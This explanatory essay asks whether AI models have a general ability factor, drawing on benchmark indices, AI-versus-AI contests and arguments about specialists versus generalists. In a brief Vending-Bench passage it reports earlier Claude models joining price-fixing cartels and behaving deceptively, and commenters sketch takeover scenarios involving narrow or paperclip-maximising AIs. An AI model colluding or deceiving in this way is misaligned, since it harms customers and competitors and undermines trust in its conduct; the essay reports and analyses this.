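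A general factor describes how members of a group differ from each other, so an ability they all share equally doesn't show up in it. Among people, those who multiply quickly also tend to read well, but a pocket calculator multiplies faster than any of them and can't read at all. Spearman found his correlations in people, and they need not hold for other kinds of agent. To find out whether another kind of agent has a general factor, we have to test many agents of that kind.

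### Early studies of language models

Language models are well suited to this because hundreds of them have taken many of the same tests, called benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a general factor that accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, more than in people. The factor also accounted for about 94 per cent of the variation in models' total scores across all the tests, compared with a figure in the mid to high 80s for people. They cautioned that the tests covered a narrower range than a full human intelligence test, and they declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence".

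Another early study, by Burnell and colleagues, found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text). The *ADELE technical blog*, about a later project that measures which abilities a test demands, attributes such conflicting results partly to sets of tests that cover too few abilities. This is a serious problem for any claim about how many factors there are. For example, a researcher who gives only reading tests is likely to find one factor, but adding vision tests might split it in two.

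The choice of models matters as well. Here are four imaginary models, two old and two new:

| Model | Reading test | Maths test |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 10 | 20 |
| Old B | 20 | 10 |
| New C | 80 | 90 |
| New D | 90 | 80 |

The correlation between the reading and maths tests is 0.96, but within each generation, the model with the higher reading score has the lower maths score. Using reading scores to predict which model is better at maths would give the right answer for every pair of an old and a new model, but the wrong answer for both pairs from the same generation. This is a problem for forecasting because serious rivals usually belong to the same generation.

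Real data have some of this problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reports in *Benchmark correlations* a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks. If the scores follow bell curves, then for two models picked at random, the one that leads on one benchmark also leads on another about 77 per cent of the time. But Epoch warns that models released years apart will be in the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations. The results for one of its measures cover models from 2019 to 2025.

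### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch combines the benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. If its ability is one unit higher, the expected score is 73 per cent with a slope of 1 and 95 per cent with a slope of 3, so a steep benchmark separates models of similar ability better. This is close to Elo's formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent, but a benchmark, unlike an opponent, doesn't respond to what the model does.

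A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them in the published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

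The fit is good for such a simple formula. The predictions accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variance in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. A better test is whether the ability scores predict something that wasn't used to calculate them. Ho and colleagues tried METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human. They fitted a line to about 60 per cent of the models and checked it on the rest. The combined ability score accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62 per cent for the typical single benchmark. A few benchmarks did better than the combined score, but with very little data.

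This is evidence that a single score can predict performance on tasks that weren't used to calculate it. However, the models in METR's data also span several years, and they did the tasks alone.

### What is left over

Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do. They found, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better.

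Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a pattern in these differences. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variance as possible, then a second sum that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and its weights on the benchmarks were all positive. (This isn't quite the same calculation as a factor analysis. For the three tests of memory, speed and care, the first component accounts for two thirds of the variance and the general factor for half.)

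The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weights to vision tests and very hard mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name. It was barely larger than random data would produce, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models, so by itself it would be weak evidence. But it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

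Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which the first component would explain so much. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but customers want them all. Scores then rise together because a company with more money and computing power improves every ability at once.

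Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, just as people's test scores would under Spearman's and Thomson's accounts. But on a task that no developer had thought to work on, the index should still predict which model does better in the deep world, while it might predict very little in the contingent one. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. An unusual benchmark could help test which world we are in, but it's hard to know what is unusual for a model without knowing what was in its training data.

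### When the leader comes second

The index doesn't explain everything, because a model with a higher score can still do worse on some benchmarks. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Fable scored 65.0 per cent and Astra 57.2 when both could use tools such as web search, according to OpenAI's own table of results. Both companies have since released newer versions.

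Two slightly older models show an even larger reversal. The software developer Simon Willison noted that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks in 55 fields, which was 13.1 points more than Claude Fable 5. But on SWE-Bench Pro, another test of software work, Fable scored 80 per cent and Sol 64.6. In an audit it had just published, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. That is a good reason to distrust the second result, although OpenAI also had a reason to look for faults in a test where its model did badly. A broken task can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, so we can't tell from the estimate alone which model the faults helped.

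The index is meant to measure broad ability, not to predict every comparison, so these reversals don't refute it. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 could do as well at mathematics as we would expect from a model with 160. Epoch adds that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own field. If a forecaster knows which field the contest will be in, the index for that field is probably the better guide, though it rests on fewer tests.

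### A model and its harness

A language model by itself only produces text. To play a game or use a computer, it needs a harness, which is software that shows it what is happening, records earlier steps and turns its answers into actions. The model and harness together make up the agent.

The harness can change the score a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes it in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* as requiring the same handling of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation that real tasks do. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in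 view during a long game.

The first result is better for comparing models, because every company's model gets the same help, while the second is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's software would get. Comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with a rival's score on the standard harness would be a mistake, as would using either number to predict a contest in which Astra has a third harness. The scores behind the index have the same problem, because many come from outside sources that test different models with different harnesses.

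### Programs that fight each other

The benchmarks described so far test each model alone. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) has language models compete by writing programs that play against each other. In each round, the models edit their programs, and then the programs compete in an arena, such as a game of poker or a battle between simulated tanks. Neither model can see its rival's code, but both receive the records of earlier rounds.

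Eight models competed in six arenas. Every pair played ten tournaments of 15 rounds in each arena, which makes 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. All the models used the same simple harness. Yang and colleagues then calculated Elo ratings for each arena and overall. These are the ratings of the top three models:

| Arena | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 1339 | 1357 | 1470 |
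| Core War | 1199 | 1348 | 1641 |
| Halite | 1522 | 1576 | 1408 |
| Poker | 1599 | 1277 | 1248 |
| RoboCode | 1409 | 1338 | 1361 |
| RobotRumble | 1293 | 1309 | 1423 |
| Overall | 1360 | 1343 | 1389 |

We can compare this with the general abilities that Ho and colleagues estimated at about the same time. They gave GPT-5 an ability of 2.65 and OpenAI's older model o3 an ability of 2.51. GPT-5 does have the higher overall rating in CodeClash, but o3 has the higher rating in four of the six arenas. GPT-5 comes out ahead overall mainly because it is so much better at poker. Ho and colleagues also put GPT-5 or its successor at the top of their scale, above Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude came first in CodeClash. (The comparison is rough, because the two studies may not have run the models with the same settings.)

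Even the overall CodeClash rating poorly predicts who wins in a particular arena. Claude leads GPT-5 by 29 points, which implies a 54 per cent chance of winning a tournament between them. But the arena ratings imply that Claude would win 68 per cent of tournaments at BattleSnake and GPT-5 would win 88 per cent at poker. Larger gaps in the overall rating are more reliable, as each of the top three models has a higher rating in every arena than either of the bottom two, Grok Code Fast and Qwen3 Coder.

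Yang and colleagues also found that recent defeats mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of its rounds overall, but less than a third of those immediately after a loss. They attribute this to a failure to rethink a losing strategy. Part of the drop is probably a selection effect, since a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent or playing in an arena that doesn't suit it. In either case, a forecaster who had watched the first few rounds would do better than one who knew only the ratings.

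The number of competitors also matters. In 20 Core War tournaments with six models each, the models ranked in much the same order as in one-on-one play. But the winner of a round differed from the previous round's winner 48 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent with two players. The tournament winner took 29 per cent of the points on average, compared with 78 per cent with two players.

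### Board games, poker and Werewolf

Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, runs a larger series called Game Arena, in which the models choose the moves themselves. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says the final rankings come from every model playing every other, with over a hundred matches planned per pair. Chessdom reports that the first chess ranking used more than 40 matches per pair. Eight models took part, so they played at least 1,120 games. Kaggle also held a three-day exhibition, which o3 won.

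Ho and colleagues' scale would have helped somewhat in predicting the exhibition. Of the competitors whose abilities they list, o3 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest, at 2.51, ahead of o4-mini at 2.47 and Claude Opus 4 at 2.26. The winner was one of the top two. But this is only one tournament, and Ho and colleagues published their estimates after it.

Game Arena later added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is lying. In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in every ranking, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Google had launched Gemini 3 with a table showing it ahead on 19 varied benchmarks. These results are the best evidence here for a general score, because the same two models led in games that require quite different skills. Some caution is warranted because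 Google makes these models and helped set up the competition, but anyone can watch the matches.

A high general score doesn't help much against a specialist. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games of chess. None of them beat Maia-1100, a chess program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Maia only plays chess, so any broad index would place it far below all 13 models.

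### Running a shop next door to a rival

Vending-Bench allows a more direct comparison between working alone and competing, because the same task comes in both forms. Andon Labs, which created it, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending-machine business. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with complaints. In the single-player version, the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay each other.

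In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the one-player version, in which a model runs the business alone, with an average of $11,182. But it came second in an Arena round against two competitors that month, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. The $400 gap between the top two could easily be luck in a single round, and Opus 5 still did well, as its one-player result suggested.

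Which tactics a model is willing to use may matter too. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than earlier Claude models in both versions. It also took part in fewer price-fixing cartels, and Andon Labs found none of the deceptive behaviour seen in the earlier models. If avoiding these tactics cost it money, this is the disadvantage that Carlsmith described, and a test of general ability wouldn't reveal it.

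### Informal matches

Some newer models have played each other only in informal matches. Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* (2026) describes a tournament on a YouTube channel in which Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.2 Astra six games to none at the fighting game Mortal Kombat II. Opus was Anthropic's second-best public model, and Astra was OpenAI's best. The game froze five times per second of play to let the models see it, and each model had up to 20 seconds to choose its next moves.

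Evenly matched players would produce a 6–0 result, one way or the other, about once in 32 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the games weren't independent tests of the two models, because each model used the same software throughout, which it had written to read the game and press the buttons. Claude spent about twice as long preparing as its rival. The referees stopped the first final because Claude's software was suggesting which attack to use, when the rules required the model to choose. They restarted the match after replacing the suggestions with plain facts. The result is therefore better evidence about each model combined with the software it wrote, after one period of practice, than about the models in general.

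Freedom Bunker also reports that, a month earlier, teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents had beaten teams of Opus 5.5 agents by six rounds to three at Bed Wars, a Minecraft game in which the GPT side attacked and the Claude side defended. This doesn't contradict the Mortal Kombat result, because the GPT model was different and the roles were unequal, but someone who had seen only one of the matches would have formed the wrong impression of the other.

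### What a proper test would need

These trials were meant to rank models, not to test whether a general score could have predicted the winners. The comparisons above therefore combine separate results, often for only two or three models, and they don't show how often the index predicts the winner.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) describes a system that could provide better data. It ranks language models over ten games, including board games, games with hidden information and games that depend on conversation. Each game counts equally, however many matches it has, and a profile records which skills each game requires. The system also concentrates matches on pairs of models whose order is still uncertain, which reduced the number of matches by about 62 per cent.

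To test a general score against results like these, a researcher would need to fix the scores before the games begin, since Epoch AI's values can shift as new benchmark results arrive. Epoch leaves Elo-style ratings out of its general index because they don't fit on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving them out helps keep the index separate from the contests it would be used to predict. The researcher would also need to count pairs of similar models separately, because in many of the easy pairs the winner could be predicted from release dates alone.

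## Why can weakness in one skill lose to a broader opponent?

None of the 13 language models in the ChessArena study could beat Maia, a program that plays chess like a human amateur, but they competed with it only at chess. Maia could not stop an opponent from deleting its files. An agent that excels in one domain, or field of related tasks, may be helpless against an opponent that acts in another. Yudkowsky included this idea in his definition of intelligence.

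### The tiger and the poisoned meat

In October 2008 Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. "Efficient" refers to the division by resources that Hanson disputed. The summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* says one could also divide by the optimisation that had already gone into the system. "Cross-domain" matters more in a conflict. *General intelligence*, a reference article, describes an ability to learn many domains that evolution didn't supply as instincts. In its example, bees build hives by instinct and beavers build dams, while a human who has watched both can imagine a dam with a honeycomb inside.

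Yudkowsky was answering people who say that a tiger can still eat you however clever you are. He agreed that it can if someone throws you naked into a pit with no time to prepare. Within its own domain, a tiger adjusts to what you do. If you run, it follows, and if you climb a tree, it waits below, although a reader pointed out that tigers climb trees. But a tiger can't recognise poisoned meat as part of a plan to kill it, so a person with poison and enough time can win without being good at fighting tigers.

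His other example is Deep Blue, which examined hundreds of millions of chess moves per second to beat Kasparov. If the rules had allowed it, Kasparov could have won by knocking the computer off the table. That would have taken very little optimisation, and Deep Blue had no way to resist. So bits of optimisation power in one domain don't cancel out bits in another. An agent with 40 bits at chess can lose to an opponent with one bit at the power switch if the chess agent can't switch itself back on.

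*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* argues against measuring intelligence by skill at chess alone, because in real life taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand would be creative, not illegal. But many contests have enforced rules, which protect a specialist like Maia from most of what a broader opponent could do. The broader agent also needs time to prepare and a way to act in the other domain, and it has neither in the pit.

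One commenter objected that people can be poisoned too, because we look for evidence that confirms what we already believe and have poor intuitions about statistics. During the 2008 financial crisis, the commenter asked whether opaque mortgage-backed securities were any different from the tiger's meat. Yudkowsky thought they were different, because human buyers, unlike the tiger, can work out what the seller is doing and fight back if they think of it.

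The Go program KataGo has lost to an adversary that was no broader than it and much worse at ordinary Go, which shows that an agent can have a fatal weakness inside its own domain. Breadth helps by leaving fewer weaknesses for an opponent to exploit, but a narrow opponent can still win if it finds one.

### Armstrong's three skills

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Armstrong asked whether a general intelligence would be formidable in many domains or whether specialists would outclass it. Wei Dai commented that humans can specialise in hundreds of occupations, such as programming and chemical engineering. Dai asked why evolution hadn't already filled these niches with specialised species if building a generalist and letting it specialise isn't one of the best ways to master a domain.

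Armstrong took this to imply that a being with very low intelligence of one kind would be overpowered by a more general one. He added a model in which every being has three kinds of intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100, and

power = social skill × spatial skill × scientific skill

He then imagined three beings that take equal effort to build.

| Social, spatial, scientific | Total skill | Power |
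|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 45 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 110 | 2,500 |

The specialist has the most power, even though multiplying the scores penalises unevenness, because the same effort gives it far more skill in total. If its 110 points were spread evenly, its power would be about 49,300, but Armstrong assumed that an even spread takes much more effort per point. The result is sensitive to this assumption. If the same effort could instead produce a generalist with 14 in every skill, the generalist would win by 2,744 to 2,500.

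He gave two reasons why specialised skill might be easier to develop. High social intelligence might not be very hard to build, but might depend on a delicate balance that adding spatial skill would upset. Or an AI might find it easier to improve itself in a narrow domain. He claimed only that this didn't seem impossible. He concluded from the model that the most dangerous AI might combine a bare minimum of general intelligence with an overwhelming advantage in one narrow kind of intelligence. This resembles what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls "savant" AI, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe as superhuman in restricted applications and far below humans elsewhere.

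When an agent's power is the product of its skill scores, one very low score can outweigh high scores elsewhere. An agent with scores of 100, 100 and 0 has no power, and loses to one that scores 1 in all three skills. For an agent with scores of 100, 5 and 5, raising one of the fives to 6 increases its power by 20 per cent, as much as raising the 100 to 120. So a specialist that has to win this kind of contest should usually work on its weaknesses next, unless adding a point to a weak skill takes more than 20 times as much effort as adding one to its best skill.

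Multiplying scores also requires a meaningful zero. Doubling the units for one skill doubles everybody's power and leaves the order unchanged. But suppose we decide that 4 on the old scale means no skill, and subtract 4 from every score. The three beings then have powers of 216, 256 and 96, and the specialist drops from first to last. Nobody knows where zero social intelligence lies, so these figures illustrate the argument but can't settle who would win.

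### Who picks the test?

Armstrong's product suits a task that needs every skill, such as an expedition that fails if it lacks any one of money, a ship or a map. Other contests may depend on a single skill. If the opponent chooses which one, an agent is only as safe as its weakest skill, so the natural score is the minimum, whereas it is the maximum if the agent chooses. Neither rule is part of Armstrong's model. Here are three ways to divide 30 points of skill.

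| Profile | Product | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 20, 5, 5 | 500 | 5 | 20 |
| 30, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The even profile is best under the product and the minimum. If two skills average t, with one d points above it and the other d points below, their product is (t + d)(t − d) = t² − d², which is largest when d is zero. The minimum can't be higher than the average, and equals it only when all the skills are equal. Under the maximum, the best profile puts everything into one skill. An average would give all three profiles a score of 10, although they would perform very differently.

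Armstrong's three beings have different totals because he assumed that their skills take different amounts of resources to acquire. Even under that assumption, the generalist has the highest minimum skill level, 10 compared with 5 for each of the others, while the specialist has the highest maximum, 100 compared with 20 and 10. So the choice between them depends on the kind of contest as well as on the resources needed to acquire skill.

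An agent's minimum or maximum skill predicts the winner exactly only when the opponent is equally good at everything. Suppose one agent picks the skill they compete in, and the agent with the higher score in that skill always wins. An agent whose minimum is 10 beats an opponent with 7 in every skill, whatever the opponent picks. But an opponent with skills of 9, 9 and 40 has a lower minimum than an agent with 10 in everything, and would still beat it by picking the third skill. If the agent with 10 in everything picked instead, it would win by choosing either of the first two.

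If neither of two agents dominates the other and their skills aren't identical, each is better at something, so whichever agent picks the test wins. A forecaster who knows which agent will pick doesn't need an overall score. For example, a person who kills a tiger with poisoned meat has picked the test, while the tiger would have picked a fight in a pit. Unlike commanders in Colonel Blotto, who can move troops between battlefields, these agents can't move points between skills, so they can't prepare for the test after learning what it is. If chance picks the test, the best skill profile depends on how uncertain the agent is about which test it will face.

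### Does breadth cost too much?

Most of the case for specialists rests on how hard it is to build a broad agent. Armstrong's evidence was the history of AI up to 2014. Researchers had expected general intelligence from the start, but they got a chess program, a machine that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and cars that could steer through traffic and do little else. This evidence is much weaker now, because a single language model writes software, answers questions in dozens of subjects and plays poker. It is better at some of these tasks than others, but it is much broader than any system Armstrong could cite.

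*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is true, but no agent faces infinitely many tasks. In a contest, an agent needs only the skills that the task requires or that an opponent can force it to use.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from interference also applies to a handful of tasks. When one network learns several tasks, they can compete for its capacity, and a change that improves one can make another worse. Researchers call this negative transfer. Generalist organisms face a similar trade-off, since they carry traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore doubt that an AI built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry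 could match a specialist at either. They point to AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains in predicting protein shapes because its designers built and trained it for that job.

They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can also help, if the tasks share an underlying structure. How much an agent must give up to be broad therefore depends on the particular skills, so Armstrong's assumptions about that trade-off might be right for one set of skills and wrong for another. Even if AlphaFold is better at predicting protein structures than any generalist, a generalist can use AlphaFold. The specialist's advantage lasts only while its rival can't obtain a copy, hire it or learn its methods.

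Goldfeder and colleagues also consider human intelligence specialised, so they do not accept humans as a counterexample. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, and it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does. We find walking easy and chess hard because our ancestors needed to walk to survive, and we seldom notice the tasks we are hopeless at.

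Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in 2025 that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that we don't have enough of any of them, so in practice we can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

Humans can poison a tiger because we can act in a domain that it can't deal with. This doesn't require us to be general by any absolute standard, so the practical limits on generality, which seem real, don't protect the tiger. A creature that can solve a millionth of all possible problems may easily outmanoeuvre one that can solve a billionth, as long as the extra problems include some that matter in the contest.

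### One method or many?

How hard it is for an agent to become good at many skills may depend on how general intelligence works. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* contrasts two hypotheses. Under the compact hypothesis, one method works well across real-world domains, so an agent that gets better at predicting one thing also gets better at predicting others. Under the ensemble hypothesis, an efficient general intelligence consists of many narrow methods and something to select, create and combine them, so improving one method does little for the rest.

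Armstrong's specialist would be surprising in a compact world, because whatever raised its social skill to 100 should also have raised its other skills above 5. It is much more plausible in an ensemble world, where a designer has to develop each skill separately.

The human brain looks more like an ensemble. Damage to one part of an adult's visual cortex can leave them unable to tell faces apart but still largely able to tell objects apart, and a much rarer condition does the reverse. Face recognition itself becomes specialised during infancy. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. However, in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other tasks, such as reading braille, which suggests that it can learn to do more than process vision.

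The essay leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, with little confidence. Evolution might have started with an ensemble and had no way to switch to something better. The essay also suggests that a world with more structure to exploit should favour compact methods, but a commenter doubted this. An agent searching for high ground on a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes has a lot to gain, but it has to find and climb each spike separately, so no single simple method does well. Our world may be simple underneath and still require different methods in different places.

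The same commenter thought the essay's two classes left out the distinction between agents with a fixed set of narrow methods and agents that can make a new method when they need it. The essay's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly about the second kind, and that being better at making methods would help an agent learn a new domain faster without making it more accurate in all its old domains. The commenter placed humans somewhere between the two kinds.

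Whether an agent can make new methods may matter more for predicting winners than whether it is compact. If it can, a weakness lasts only until the agent has learned enough to defend itself. A castaway who can't swim but could learn in a week is in danger at sea for a week, while the tiger is in danger from poisoned meat for life. Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure intelligence by how quickly an agent acquires new skills. This makes their position less opposed to breadth than their paper's title suggests, since an agent that could quickly specialise in anything useful would have few lasting weaknesses.

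Learning quickly doesn't protect an agent from an opponent that needs only one chance to win. If the agent's first mistake is fatal, the outcome depends on the skills it has at the time.

### Joining specialists together

Several specialists might together replace a generalist, but only if they keep enough of their strength when combined. Suppose we join Armstrong's social specialist (100, 5, 5) to a spatial specialist (5, 100, 5). If each keeps its full strength, the pair has skills of 100, 100 and 5 and a power of 50,000, 20 times that of either alone. But Armstrong imagined that putting them in one brain might instead produce skills of 21, 21 and 5. The combination would then have a power of 2,205, less than a single specialist's 2,500, despite taking twice the effort.

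Armstrong usually pictured a dangerous AI as a network of specialists, but he suspected that connecting them would be hard. People with computers are more general than people without them, and organisations are more general than their members, but both have their own blind spots.

A commenter replied that the best way to combine experts is already known. The weighted majority algorithm lets forecasters vote on what will happen next and reduces the influence of those who turn out to be wrong. This works when they are all forecasting the same thing. The answer was that the hard part is combining experts in different areas, such as a program that is good with people and one that predicts the stock market. Someone planning a voyage like Columbus's has to divide their time between charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, and an expert on each task can't say how to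 do that.

People don't learn to get on with each other by predicting strings of ones and zeros, even if every prediction problem can in principle be put in that form, as the commenter insisted in arguing that there is only one area. An agent that had to translate a quarrel into binary before responding would probably lose to one that didn't. A team of specialists also needs a member or procedure with enough breadth to know what the others are for. Goldfeder and colleagues, who favour composing specialists, say that engineers should design this coordination and not take it for granted.

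A person can sometimes supply the breadth that an AI lacks. Another commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a purely narrow AI becomes something like the 100, 5, 5 being as soon as a human uses it. A forecaster who scored only the AI would then underestimate the AI and human together.

Specialists can also stay separate and trade. If castaway A is very good at fishing but can't mend boats, it can give B fish in exchange for mending its boat. For most purposes this is as good as A mending the boat itself, and both castaways are better off than if each had spent months learning the other's trade. But A can't rely on B's skills in a contest against B, so if the two fall out over the spring, A has no one to mend its boat. A third party might also stop the trade by threatening B or offering it more, whereas skills that A has itself are harder for a rival to take away.

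### When one skill is enough

A specialist doesn't need to coordinate with anyone if its one skill can decide the contest. One commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of a narrow system for designing weapons or viruses, which would be dangerous in the wrong hands even if it couldn't hold a conversation. Something close to the maximum rule applies here, because the attacker has chosen the domain and the victims have to respond in it.

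The commenter was replying to someone who had pointed out that a narrow intelligence can try only one approach, which has to work, while a general one can search through many. Suppose a specialist's only plan succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and a generalist has five plans that each succeed 20 per cent of the time. The specialist does better if each gets only one attempt, but if the generalist can try all five plans and their chances are independent, at least one succeeds 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). That advantage would disappear if a single defence stopped all five. The two sides largely agreed in the end that a general intelligence would be more powerful if it could exist, but that a narrow one might already be powerful enough to kill everyone, and that extra power hardly matters beyond that point.

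Another commenter imagined an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible but is mediocre at mining, exploration and research. Humanity might corner and destroy it before it learned to spread to other planets. A group of different specialists could be harder to stop, because they would attack in more ways at once and people would struggle to coordinate a defence against all of them.

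The commenters also discussed minds that run a thousand times faster than ours. One asked whether an average person would take over the world if they lived for 75,000 years. The reply was that speed is quite different from a long life. If you box with someone who has twice your stamina, you lose after a long and even fight, but against someone who moves twice as fast, you may never land a punch. Speed is a broad advantage because it helps in almost every domain, but it can't replace skills that are missing altogether. The commenter who asked about a long life, for example, was not worried about chicken minds running at a thousand times normal speed.

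A specialist could beat every rival and still fail at whatever it wanted power for. A commenter compared the being with skills of 100, 5 and 5 to a dictator who is very good at manipulating people and taking power, but stupid about what to do with it afterwards.

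## Does an uncertain environment require broad competence?

An agent may need many skills even if nobody is trying to beat it, because it may not know what conditions it will face. A castaway alone on an island has to deal with storms, droughts and illness in whatever order they come. Results from cybernetics (the study of control), evolutionary biology and the theory of AI agents each prove something narrower than the claim they seem to support, that such an agent must be broadly competent.

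### Matching responses to disturbances

In the 1950s the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby studied agents that try to keep something steady while their environment disturbs it. According to his law of requisite variety, such an agent needs enough different responses to match the disturbances.

Suppose the wind carries a castaway's raft east of the camp every night by a whole number of kilometres from 1 to 8. The castaway can either leave the raft where it is or tow it 4 kilometres back. If the castaway tows it only when it has drifted 5 kilometres or more, it always ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 kilometres from camp. No rule can leave fewer than four possible positions, because one of the two responses must cover at least four of the eight distances, and the same response to different distances leaves the raft in different places. To get the raft back to camp every time, the castaway would need eight responses,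 one for each distance.

If we measure variety in bits, the law is

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

which here gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), Ashby related this to a theorem of Claude Shannon's about how much error a correction channel can remove from a message.

The argument assumes that different disturbances produce different outcomes if the response stays the same. This is true of the raft but not of a good roof, which keeps a castaway dry in eight kinds of weather. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page, allows for such cases by also subtracting a term for buffering, which reduces variety without any action by the agent. If sandbanks stopped the raft at one place after a drift of 1 or 2 kilometres, at another after 3 or 4, and so on, they would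 remove one bit of variety, and two responses could then leave as few as two outcomes.

In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) calls the law "a limited tautology" and complains that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore many phenomena that contradict it. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a page of notes on his work, calls it a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Both descriptions seem fair, because the law is certain where its assumption holds, but we have to check that assumption for each environment.

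Even where the assumption holds, the law concerns the number of possible outcomes, regardless of how good they are. If the castaway doesn't mind walking 4 kilometres to the raft, two responses are enough. An agent can also have many responses but few skills. For example, someone who can tow a raft eight different distances may be unable to do anything else. So the law proves that an agent needs a certain number of responses, but a narrow agent may already have them.

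### Good years and bad years

In the 1960s the biologist Richard Levins analysed when organisms in a changing environment should specialise. His answer depended on how much worse a generalist does than a specialist in each condition, and on whether an individual experiences many conditions during its life or only one. Comparing two populations of plants in a place where wet and dry years are equally likely shows why both factors matter.

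| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in a wet year | × 4 | × 1.5 |
| Growth in a dry year | × 0.1 | × 1.5 |
| Average (arithmetic mean) | 2.05 | 1.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.63 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 plants after five wet and five dry years | 10 | 57,665 |

The specialist has the higher average yearly growth, but its population shrinks over time because growth multiplies from year to year. A wet year and a dry year together multiply the population by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The geometric mean, √0.4 or about 0.63, is the constant yearly multiplier that would give the same result. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* explains that the geometric mean determines long-term success when conditions fluctuate, and that it equals the arithmetic mean when they don't.

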